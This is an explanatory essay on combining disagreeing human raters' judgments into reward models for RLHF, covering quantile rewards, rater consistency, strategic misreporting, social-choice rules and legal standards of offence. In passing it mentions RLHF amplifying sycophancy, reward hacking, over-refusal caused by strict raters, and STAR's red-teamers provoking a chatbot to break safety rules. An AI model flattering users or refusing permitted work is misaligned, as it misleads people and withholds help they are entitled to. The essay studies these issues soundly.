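On RewardBench, a small Llama model trained on MultiPref was 71.7% accurate with Bradley-Terry, 73.2% with an ordinary bell curve and 78.4% to 82.1% with thresholds. Some of the gain from thresholds may come from the knowledge of the stronger models that supplied the labels. On a second benchmark, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

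The missing scale doesn't matter for ranking responses to the same prompt, because doubling every mean and standard deviation also doubles every quantile and leaves the order unchanged. It does matter if the developer wants to reject every response whose 20% quantile falls below a fixed score, or to find the most divisive prompts. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices alone are consistent with a different scale for each prompt.

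### What else an even split can hide

Response A wins 49.5% of its comparisons with B. This could mean that the ten raters have a lasting disagreement, that all of them are nearly indifferent, or that most wanted to call a tie but the form didn't let them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no one can distinguish these cases using only anonymous forced choices. Researchers can detect hidden ties by letting raters declare them, and lasting disagreement by asking the same rater twice.

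If two raters each compare A and B once, they disagree 50% of the time. A rater who compares them twice, without remembering the first answer, changes their answer 32% of the time on average. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be about 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that doubling the gap between the two figures gives the variance in raters' lasting preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here the variance is about 0.35.

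Pairwise choices also can't show whether the same people object to different responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for rewards that follow a bell curve and shows that asking raters for the best of three responses solves the problem. Suppose three responses each win half of their comparisons with the others, but each rater likes the first two almost equally. In three-way choices, the third response wins about half the time and the other two each win about a quarter. If the rewards were unrelated and equally spread out, each response would win a third of the time. A developer needs this information to tell whether one group objects to many responses or different groups object to each.

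### Training still needs one number

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single reward for each response, so the developer has to reduce the predicted spread to one number before training the language model. The table shows how several common ways of doing this would work if the reward model predicted the ten raters' scores perfectly. The last column covers a case where only one of the ten notices the condescending remark.

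| Number used as the reward | A | B, if three object | B, if one objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 20% quantile | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5% quantile | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 4 | 3.55 | 4.34 |

Each row gives the objectors a different amount of influence, and the choice of quantile determines whose tolerance threshold counts. Under the 20% quantile, more than a fifth of raters have to object before their score becomes the reward, so three objectors are enough but one is not. A 40% quantile would give B a 5 even with three objectors. A 1% quantile comes close to the lowest-score rule.

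Quantiles don't reflect why raters object. The 20% quantile would still give B a 2 if B contained no condescending remark and the three raters had simply disliked a harmless phrase, because the predicted spread would be the same. A distributional reward model keeps the objections that a majority vote would discard, but it doesn't record whether they are right.

Penalizing the standard deviation can also lower a response's score when some raters rate it more highly. Suppose seven raters give a response a 3 and three give it a 5. Its mean is 3.6 and its standard deviation is 0.92, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2.68. A response that everyone rates 3 keeps its score of 3 and ranks higher, although no rater prefers it. A quantile avoids this problem because raising some raters' scores never lowers it.

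Such penalties could also discourage styles that some people like. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disagreements in their two datasets and found that response length or level of detail played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. A penalty on disagreement would steer the language model away from lengths that divide raters, as well as from remarks that insult some of them.

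There is little evidence on how much risk aversion is best. Fang and colleagues used different quantiles to choose among several responses to each prompt. Lower quantiles gave better results, but another reward model scored the quality. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from their diffusion model's mean scores. When the model chose among 32 answers to questions with a correct solution, this raised its score from 57.6 to 57.8. Neither test measured whether people with low tolerance thresholds were happier with the responses.

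Pairwise calibration avoids a single reward by training a separate language model on each reward function, but the developer has to decide which model answers which user. The paper on pairwise calibration suggests showing several answers, matching the model to a user's stated preference, or picking a model at random according to its weight. In the ten-rater example, random selection would have a 70% chance of choosing the model that prefers the condescending response.

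The paper also offers a way to remove extreme reward functions, based on how often each one disagrees with a randomly chosen rater. In a general dataset, a function that differs from most raters only about condescension would probably survive. In a dataset of pairs like A and B, the function that prefers A would disagree with raters 70% of the time, and the best possible function 30%. The strictest cutoff the paper's theorem allows is about twice the minimum, or 60%, so it would remove the function that represents the three objectors.

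A developer can also use the spread to decide which responses people should examine. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, by how divisive their model predicted the responses would be. They read the top 50 and found 21 in which some AI models had complied with the request and others had refused. The judge had preferred compliance in all 21. A person who reads such cases can ask what raters object to, which the spread doesn't show.

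### Spreads from one to five labels

Most preference datasets have only one to five labels per item, which is too few for reliable soft labels, and estimating low quantiles requires far more. A panel needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of raters.

Small panels also distort measures of success. If each pair has three raters and the true split is 70 to 30, a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions still has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 / 3 = 0.07 when the developer compares it with the observed votes. That is nearly as large as the true error of 0.09 for a single function. Saravanan and colleagues found a similar problem in the simplest estimate of lasting disagreement. With five anonymous labels, that estimate would be about 0.20 too low for the ten raters. They give a correction for this bias, but it doesn't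 remove the random error.

When each response has only one label, a reward model can still learn the spread of judgments from similar responses. Suppose 100 responses contain similar condescending remarks, each rated by one person. If 30 are rated 2 and 70 are rated 5, the model can predict a 30–70 split for the next one. This works only if such remarks are common enough in the data and the model can recognize them.

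Developers might ask a language model to predict how raters would split, but training a model on questions with a single answer seems to prepare it poorly for this task. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason through problems that have one correct answer. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. The models are from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

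### Disagreement or ignorance

A wide predicted spread can also reflect the reward model's own uncertainty about the score. Developers usually measure this uncertainty by training several copies of the model from different random starting points and calculating the standard deviation of their scores. The copies tend to differ on unfamiliar material, even if every human rater would give it the same score. More training data brings the copies' scores closer together, but the ten raters would still disagree about response B. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods of measuring this uncertainty, found that none was consistently best and that results depended heavily on the model the developer started from.

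Researchers don't always separate disagreement among raters from the model's own uncertainty. The paper on good, normal and bad labels interprets the same predicted spread as both. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores AI-generated images, also predicts probabilities for score bins, but treats them only as the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, then uses both to lower a single score. A low score could then mean that people object or that the model has seen too few examples. Developers would need to decide whose objections count in the first case and collect more ratings in the second.

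Training several copies of the reward model doesn't always show whether a predicted split reflects disagreement among raters. Suppose 100 responses each make a factual claim, 30 of the claims are false, and every rater gives those responses a 2 and the others a 5. If the reward model can't distinguish the true claims from the false ones, all its copies will predict a 30–70 split for each response, as they would for the condescending remark. The developer can check by asking several people to rate the same response. If they all give it the same score, the split came from the model.

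## Telling a discerning rater from an idiosyncratic one

When three raters object to a response and seven don't, the developer has to find out whether the three are right. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume illustrated this problem with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both think it good, but one detects a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. The bystanders mock them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

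Until then, nobody could have told the two men from people who imagine flavors. Neither mentioned what the other had tasted, so a rule that required two raters to name the same flaw would have dismissed them both. Hume thought their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but much harder to prove superior. A discerning rater of AI responses usually faces the same difficulty.

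Sverdlik (1986) points out in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality* that the key shows only that leather and iron were in the wine, not that they made it worse. The bystanders could have admitted the taste and said they liked it. Similarly, the seven raters might accept that response B contains the remark but see no harm in it.

Sverdlik argues that Hume had a different method in mind, in which one side finds a principle that both accept in clear cases, then shows that it also covers the disputed case. The seven raters may agree that openly calling a user slow spoils an answer. The three can then try to show that the subtle remark implies the same thing. The method fails if the seven still can't see the resemblance, or if they decide they don't accept the principle after all.

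### What can stand in for the key

A developer who plants a flaw in an answer knows it is there and can check which raters notice it. The flaw should be subtle, because, as Hume advised, a good palate is tested with small ingredients in a mixture, not strong flavors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a test that takes less work. It shows users answers from two models, one known to perform better, and checks which they prefer. But if the better model is also the more condescending one, a discerning rater who rejects its answer gets a lower score.

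The simplest way to check an objection to an ordinary response is to show the rater the same response again some weeks later. A rater who objects to 5% of sound responses through random slips has only a 5% chance of repeating any particular slip. But a discerning rater who catches a faint flaw 60% of the time will miss it on the second reading 40% of the time, so the developer needs to repeat the check several times. The developer can also reword the response without changing its meaning. If the objection disappears, the rater was probably reacting to a particular word. Neither check would distinguish an aversion to a whole subject, such as alcohol, from discernment.

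The developer can also show the response to other raters who have passed tests on planted flaws, without telling them about the objection. Suppose every rater flags 80% of flawed responses and 5% of sound ones, and one response in ten is flawed. One objection raises the chance of a flaw to 64%. If a second rater also objects, the chance rises to 97%, and if not, it falls to 27%. These figures assume that the two raters don't share a bias, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines.

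Later events sometimes settle whether a rater is discerning or idiosyncratic, as they did within days when OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. A developer could check whether the responses a rater flags draw more complaints or cause more harm than others. But if one user in 1,000 complains about ordinary responses and two in 1,000 complain about flagged ones, the developer needs about 23,500 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Users also can't complain about a flaw they don't notice, and some who do notice it will leave without complaining.

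The last test is to point out the flaw and see whether other raters agree. Hume observed that many people who perceive beauty only faintly on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once it is pointed out to them, and the same could be true of flaws. But people may also agree out of politeness or because the argument is persuasive. The developer can measure this by pointing out invented flaws in sound responses. If raters accept 80% of the planted flaws, their agreement is informative when they accept only 10% of the invented ones, but provides very little information when they accept 70%.

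A better version gives the raters new responses afterwards and asks them to find the flaw without help. People who had only deferred to the objector would do badly. Success still wouldn't prove the feature is a flaw, because people can also learn to spot a harmless phrase that somebody else dislikes. To decide whether it is a flaw, the developer has to ask what harm it does, or whether the raters would remove it from an answer meant for them.

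Some disagreements would remain even among excellent judges. Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being wrong at any age. He also described one critic who is very sensitive to blemishes and another who forgives twenty defects for one moving passage. Both may notice the same flaws and differ only in how much they tolerate.

### Whether the rater has a preference at all

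A rater can also object without having a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF often treats such answers as preferences. A rater with no preference answers only because the task requires it. A rater with a constructed preference forms it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording may produce a different answer. A genuine preference tends to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the rater's related attitudes and predict what they do. The paper separates all three from mistakes such as misreading the task.

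The researchers propose four measures of a rater's consistency. The first two are the share of repeated items and the share of reworded items that the rater scores the same way. The third is whether the rater's choice stays the same when the two responses swap places. The fourth is the correlation between the rater's answers to different items about the same value. On a 100-point scale, they count scores within 15 points of each other as the same.

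In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to absent preferences, 14 to constructed preferences, four to mistakes and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures depend on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the figures don't show how common absent preferences are overall.

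In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent despite their different wording, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. A developer who saw only the first score might have taken this person for an unusually vigilant rater.

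Their analysis of harm labels uses another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied across randomly chosen prompts. The half of raters with the lower ratios, whom the researchers call more consistent, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

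The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the abstract, though, Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. They also report that filtering flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they simulated panels of five raters. 17 prompts changed verdict when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 did when all five came from the less consistent half. They don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

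The result suggests that filtering for consistency can make the labels stricter, but not that strict raters are more discerning. A rater who gives every prompt about drugs a 95 and every prompt about money a 10 looks highly consistent by this measure, because their scores don't vary within either theme. A rater who distinguishes a question about safe doses from a request for a methamphetamine recipe would look less consistent. The measure may therefore favor people who object to whole topics, and training on their labels could increase over-refusal.

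Age, politics, religion and other traits explained almost none of the differences in this ratio. The ratio varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008), which is another reason to test each rater separately on different subjects. The researchers recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They acknowledge that a rater who consistently applies an idiosyncratic reading of the instructions would pass. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

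### Partial pooling

Chance alone can make a rater look unusual. Suppose 200 raters have identical opinions, each gives four scores, and random error typically moves a score by about one point. The harshest rater's average will be about 1.4 points below the group's. A reward model that learned a separate adjustment for each rater might fit this difference as if it reflected better judgment.

Partial pooling guards against such overfitting by moving each rater's estimate part of the way back towards the group's average. Kagrecha and colleagues used a related method when they pulled a small panel's ratings towards a prior guess about the population. For a single rater, the formula is

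estimated departure = observed departure × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings the person has given, and k is W/B, where W is the variance within a rater's judgments and B is the variance between raters. Averaging n ratings leaves a random error with variance W/n, so the share of the observed variance between raters that reflects real differences is B / (B + W/n), which equals n / (n + W/B).

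If random error has a variance of 1 and raters' true averages have a variance of 0.25, then k = 4. The table shows what happens to a rater whose scores average 1.2 points below the group's.

| Ratings given | Share of the departure kept | Estimated departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.24 points |
| 4 | 50% | 0.60 points |
| 12 | 75% | 0.90 points |
| 36 | 90% | 1.08 points |

The true variance between the 200 raters with identical opinions is zero. If the developer's estimate of it is close to zero, k will be very large and the formula will remove almost all of the apparent differences.

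The formula does not remove a stable quirk. Suppose one rater in ten takes three points off any response that mentions alcohol. For these responses, the variance between raters is 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81, so k is about 1.2 and the formula keeps 76% of a rater's departure after four such ratings. If three raters in ten take three points off condescending responses, the variance is 1.89, k is about 0.5 and the formula keeps 88% after four ratings. The second figure is higher only because more raters share the reaction. With more ratings, both figures approach 100%, whether or not the reaction is a mistake.

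The developer also has to apply the formula separately to each kind of response. If a rater scores each of four condescending responses three points below the group and agrees with the group on 396 others, their overall average is only 0.03 points lower. An adjustment based on that average would miss the rater's insight. But separate adjustments leave fewer ratings for each kind of response, so partial pooling heavily discounts a discerning rater when a flaw is rare and few raters react to it.

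### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can also misreport their opinions to influence the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that they become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Paid contractors may not know the rule or care about the result, but users and campaigners may. Repeating the questions won't necessarily expose strategic raters, because a person can exaggerate consistently. If a developer drops people who disagree with the majority, a discerning rater may also hide objections to keep the job.

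Under Bradley-Terry pooling, a rater who makes the same choice every time moves the win rate further than one who makes it most of the time, so raters can gain influence by exaggerating. If the three raters who notice the condescending remark pretended to be certain, they would raise A's share from 49.5% to 51%, enough for A to win. Here exaggeration helps the discerning raters, but people who dislike a harmless phrase can gain influence the same way.

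Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that misreporting can also change the ranking of several responses. In the earlier example with responses P, Q and R, Q ranks first because it wins 65% of its comparisons, while P wins 60%. If two of the six raters who like P best falsely choose R over Q, Q's share falls to 55% and P ranks first.

The max-sensitivity rule makes exaggeration even easier. Suppose the lowest honest scores for two sound responses are 4 and 3. A rater who slightly prefers the second can make it win by giving the first a 1, no matter how many others disagree. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

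They show that adding up raters' rewards has the same weakness. In their example, one rater cares only about one quality, say accuracy, and the other only about another, say warmth. The first response scores 0.5 on each, and the second scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first response wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the first response's total falls to 0.5 and the second response wins. The dishonest rater gains 0.25, and the other rater's reward falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, one such rater can destroy nearly all the value the model could have provided.

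Raters can't gain by exaggerating when the developer uses the median of their preferred thresholds. Suppose five raters want thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 on a severity scale, so the median is 5. If the rater who wants 3 reports 0, the median is still 5. That rater can only move it by reporting a number above 5, which would push it further from 3. If the developer used the mean instead, reporting 0 would lower the threshold from 4.8 to 4.2. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives a similar example and notes that groups of voters can't gain by coordinating their reports either.

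A median ignores how strongly a discerning minority objects, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy has the same drawback. They estimate how much each rater values each quality, take the median for each quality, and train the model cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. With enough comparisons per rater, no rater can gain much by misreporting. But if seven raters give respect a weight of 0 and three give it a weight of 10, the median is 0 and the model ignores respect. Their proof that the method approaches the best average utility relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many raters, but in this example the mean is 3.

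Their remedy also needs an assumption about which combinations of qualities the model can produce. They prove that without this assumption, no method that fully prevents strategic misreporting can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility with k raters. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

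Rules that don't follow the middle rater can also resist exaggeration. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) recounts a 1980 result by the economist Hervé Moulin, who described all the resistant rules that treat raters equally. Each adds n + 1 fixed "phantom" scores to the n real ones and takes the median of all the scores. With ten raters, eight phantoms at the bottom of the scale and three at the top, the result is the third-lowest real score. Response B would then get a 2, and the three objectors would gain nothing by exaggerating. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) likewise finds that raters can manipulate averages but not quantiles.

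Moulin's result assumes that each rater wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. Under that assumption, even the lowest-score rule gives raters no reason to exaggerate, because the harshest rater already gets the score they want and anyone else could only lower the final score, moving it further from their own. Raters who care about which response wins don't fit the assumption. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) confirms that median rules lose their guarantee when voters can have other kinds of preferences.

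A developer might therefore do better to ask raters where the threshold should be. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) studies rules for combining the ranges that people find acceptable, and proves that a rule can resist misreporting only if it combines the lower limits separately from the upper ones. Only the upper limit matters for the severity of flaws, so the developer could use the third-strictest of ten reported thresholds. Raters who want the shared threshold to be close to their own would then have no reason to exaggerate. But three strict raters with no special discernment would set the threshold just as easily as three discerning ones.

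## Who is entitled to set the threshold

A developer who adopts the third-strictest of ten reported thresholds still has to decide which ten people to ask and justify choosing the third-strictest instead of the fifth. Both choices depend on what the raters are there to do.

### Three accounts of a rater's role

Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what a rater contributes. Under extension, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they give the designers reasons to believe something, for instance that a response contains an error. Under authority, they represent the public and share in the decision, so designers who disagree with the raters' choice should still follow it.

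If raters extend the designers' judgment, the developer should recruit people who judge as the designers would, test them against the designers' own labels and drop those who diverge too much. Disagreement is then noise around the designers' judgment, and a majority vote usually suffices. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Under extension, the designers set the threshold, so three raters who notice a condescending remark can prevail only by convincing them.

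If raters provide evidence of a fact, the developer should look for people who are good at detecting it and may leave others out. Coyne considers a yes/no label defensible for facts because of Condorcet's reasoning, but that reasoning fails for a flaw that most raters miss. When only three of ten raters can see a flaw, the other seven's failure to report it is no evidence against it, so the three should prevail. This is fair to the seven because the ratings are used to establish a fact, not to weigh the raters' wishes.

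Raters can also provide evidence of what the community thinks, as in an opinion poll. The developer then needs a representative sample and should keep the share of raters who object as a soft label, because if 30% object, that percentage is what the poll was meant to measure. Raters who are good at spotting flaws deserve no extra weight, though raters who are good at judging what other people find offensive might.

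In Coyne's view, no single rater has the authority to set the threshold, but a randomly chosen, representative group can act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Such a group usually starts from majority rule. A rater who notices more can tell the others more but gets no extra vote, just as a doctor has one vote in a referendum on health policy. The three raters can point out the condescending remark and explain what is wrong with it, but if the other seven still think the model may write such things, the majority's view sets the threshold.

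Raters who lose every vote on condescension may still have a complaint. Coyne notes that the case for majority rule is stronger when people vote on many questions, since those who lose one vote can win another, but these raters never win. A representative body could give some groups extra weight or protect the worst-off group, but it would do so for fairness, whether or not the group's members were more discerning.

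Some of these accounts conflict. A developer can't consistently call raters representatives of the public and also drop those who disagree with the designers. Coyne warns that such a developer may seem to share responsibility for harmful outputs with people who never had the power to decide. The evidence and authority accounts fit together better. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because they tend to be right and because the jurors are a random selection of citizens.

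### A wrong dose, a matter of tone and a demeaning remark

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and aggregation rule. This is easiest for factual errors. If a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer needs raters who know the right one. A single pharmacist's objection can outweigh nine other raters' approval, because the safety of the dose doesn't depend on how many people approve of it.

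Some questions that involve facts don't belong to experts. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but refusing to state it affects the public, so Coyne assigns that decision to authority.

Tone is at the other extreme, because whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer and the developer's reputation is at stake. Coyne therefore leaves the choice mainly to the designers, who may treat raters' opinions as evidence of what customers want. A rater who can't bear exclamation marks isn't entitled to set the tone, even if that rater spots them reliably.

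A demeaning remark is harder to classify. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, which calls for a representative sample. But Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, to argue that often only the people affected can foresee how something will harm them. In that case a wide range of raters matters more than a proportional sample, because if three raters in ten object, they may be the only ones who can see the harm.

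The developer can split the question again, into whether the remark implies that the user is slow and how much condescension a chatbot may show for the sake of an otherwise better answer. Raters who have heard such remarks before are probably better judges of the first question, which concerns the remark's meaning and effect. The second question is where the tolerance threshold is set. Testing how well raters recognize condescension can't answer it, so someone needs the authority to decide.

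Splitting the task also leaves the developer with several scores to combine, a problem Coyne acknowledges. Suppose response B beats response A by one point on polish and loses by two points on respect. B still wins if respect has less than half the weight of polish. Whoever chooses the weights therefore affects how condescending a response can be and still win. Coyne points out that any single reward already contains such weights, and rightly proposes asking whether extension, evidence or authority should settle them, but doesn't answer that question.

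### Counting just noticeable differences

One argument would give perceptive people more weight even in matters of taste. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in the smallest steps they can perceive, and counting each step equally, whoever feels it. Someone who perceives finer differences between two wines then has more steps at stake in the choice between them.

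Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from two main premises. The first is that people can't perceive every difference. Nobody notices one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but most people notice an extra spoonful. A person's just noticeable difference is the smallest difference they detect with a set probability, usually 75%. The second premise, called Consistency, is that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it if that person notices and prefers it, and should be indifferent if the person can't tell the difference.

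Write u_i for person i's utility, δ_i for the smallest difference in utility that person i notices, and δ_0 for society's own threshold. By Consistency, a change in one person's situation matters to society exactly when it passes that person's threshold. One noticeable step for anybody must therefore count as one step for society, which gives

W = (δ_0 / δ_1) u_1 + (δ_0 / δ_2) u_2 + … + (δ_0 / δ_n) u_n

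Here W is social welfare, apart from a constant. If two people have the same utilities but one notices differences half as large, that person's utility gets twice the weight. The theorem guarantees this sum only for differences that are whole numbers of steps.

Suppose one person prefers A to B by two noticeable steps, and another prefers B to A by one. A vote would be a tie, but A wins by one step if we add up the steps. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that people already reason this way about reserved parking for disabled drivers. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 meters, while another driver hardly notices the longer walk. Similarly, $100 makes a more noticeable difference to a poor person than to a rich one.

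The rule is closely related to averaging Bradley-Terry margins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater picks the better response 75% of the time when the margin is log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so 1.10 is one noticeable step for every rater. In the ten-rater example, the three who notice the remark prefer A by 2.94 / 1.10 = 2.7 steps each, and the other seven prefer B by about 0.8 steps each. If fractions of a step count, the totals are 8.0 for A and 5.4 for B. Edgeworth's principle is therefore an ethical reason to give everyone's margins equal weight.

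But it also favors fastidious people. The rater who rejects a harmless phrase 99.9% of the time has 6.3 steps at stake, more than the combined 5.8 steps of the nine raters who mildly prefer the response that contains it. An annoyance and an insult get the same weight in the calculation if raters notice them equally reliably.

Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a similar objection. If a connoisseur and a beginner share a fine wine and an ordinary one, the rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur. They suggest this seems unfair because the beginner could learn to appreciate good wine too, and the connoisseur may have had the money to learn first. They answer by counting steps over a lifetime. Giving the beginner some fine wine now may then produce more noticeable pleasure in total, because the beginner's palate improves. This answer works less well for flaws, because teaching people to notice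 condescension gives them something new to dislike unless the model also stops being condescending.

Edgeworth's own use of the principle is a warning that a group allowed to judge whose perceptions are finest can easily choose its own. He concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should have more wealth, and he thought supposed differences in this capacity could justify privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he based his theory on evolutionary biology and the psychology of perception.

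The rule also handles unnoticed harm badly. A patient who can't tell a wrong dose from a right one when reading an answer has no noticeable step for the rule to count, but may suffer later. Argenziano and Gilboa are uneasy about a related case, in which society takes one cent from everybody to make one person rich, because it feels like deception and the losses may become noticeable in the long run. A rater's fine perception is therefore a good reason to believe their report of a flaw, but a much weaker reason to put their comfort ahead of other people's.

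### From the most susceptible reader to the average person

Courts had to choose between the standards of sensitive and ordinary people long before AI developers did. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roth v. US* (1957), an early obscenity standard from the English case *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868) let a court judge a work by the effect of an isolated excerpt on "particularly susceptible persons". Some American courts adopted this standard, but later ones rejected it.

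*Roth* replaced the susceptible reader with the average person and changed how much of the work that reader had to consider. In 1966, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test as whether the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to prurient interest, as the average person would judge it by contemporary community standards.

Both changes would matter for response B. A court would reject B if it judged the response by its worst sentence and its most easily hurt reader, much as the max-sensitivity rule does. It would accept B if it considered the average reader's reaction to the whole response, since most of B is good and seven of ten raters like it. The comparison isn't exact, because *Hicklin* concerned a text's effect on susceptible readers, who might not have objected to it themselves.

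The Court was cautious because it wanted obscenity standards to protect freedom of speech for works that treat sex without appealing to prurient interest. Over-refusal is a similar problem when a developer trains a model to avoid whatever might upset its most sensitive reader. But the average person is a poor judge of a harm that falls mainly on a minority.

### The reasonable woman

Harassment law produced a standard between these two. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered the case of Kerry Ellison, a revenue agent whose colleague kept pursuing her after she turned down his invitations. He gave her a note saying he had cried over her, then sent a three-page letter about watching her and "experiencing" her from afar. A lower court had called his conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and dismissed the case.

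The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. It asked whether a reasonable woman would consider the conduct serious or frequent enough to create an abusive workplace, and it did not accept the colleague's good intentions as a defense. The judges thought a supposedly neutral "reasonable person" tended to reflect men's experience. They reasoned that because women are far more often victims of sexual assault, a woman may fear that mild harassment will lead to violence, while a man may see only clumsy courtship.

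The court used the standard of a reasonable woman rather than that of the individual victim, partly to protect employers from the "idiosyncratic concerns of the rare hyper-sensitive employee". It found that Ellison's fear could be reasonable, and noted that her supervisor had also taken the matter seriously. In the terms used for raters, the supervisor's reaction helped to distinguish discernment from idiosyncrasy. The court also expected the standard to change as reasonable women's views changed, so a developer who followed its example would have to collect new ratings periodically.

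One judge dissented, arguing that men can understand how such conduct affects women, that a single standard should protect everyone, and that the majority had assumed a difference between the sexes without hearing evidence. He also asked what would happen if a man and a woman complained about the same conditions in the same workplace. Raters from two groups could likewise demand different thresholds for the same response.

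For AI responses, the court's approach suggests asking what a reasonable member of the affected group would object to. A majority vote within that group could decide this. Suppose a group makes up 10% of raters. If 80% of the group and 10% of other raters object to a demeaning response, 17% of raters object overall. Suppose also that 5% of every group objects to a harmless response. The table shows how often a panel of five would reject each response.

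| Rule | Demeaning response rejected | Harmless response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five random raters | 4% | 0.1% |
| Any objection from five random raters | 61% | 23% |
| Majority of five group members | 94% | 0.1% |

The group majority does best here because most members recognize the insult. If only 30% of members did, the majority would usually miss it too, and the developer would again need to identify the discerning raters within the group. The developer must also decide which group a response affects, which is fairly clear for an ethnic slur but less so for a remark that might hurt any beginner.

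### Matching raters to the people concerned

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind tested a chatbot for harmful behavior by having 225 people try to provoke it into breaking safety rules, which produced 8,360 conversations. When a conversation targeted a demographic group, raters of the same gender or ethnicity normally judged it. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

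The researchers gave two reasons for matching raters to groups, which correspond to two of Coyne's accounts. The first is that group members know more about the insults and stereotypes used against them, so their judgments are better evidence. The second is that affected communities arguably deserve priority in judging offense against themselves, which is a claim to authority.

To measure the effect of matching raters to the targeted group, the researchers also had outsiders judge some of the conversations. For hate speech, group members thought the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives the combined figure for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another, but it should be about 41% if both separate figures are right.

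These results partly answer the dissenting judge in *Ellison*. Group members and outsiders judged hate speech differently, but they could still have agreed on most verdicts. Objecting more often also doesn't prove that a rater is more discerning, because nobody knew independently which conversations broke the rules.

In their explanations, group members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and to accept a response because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. If this pattern is general, a developer couldn't replace matched raters with outsiders with a lower tolerance threshold, because the outsiders would object to different things.

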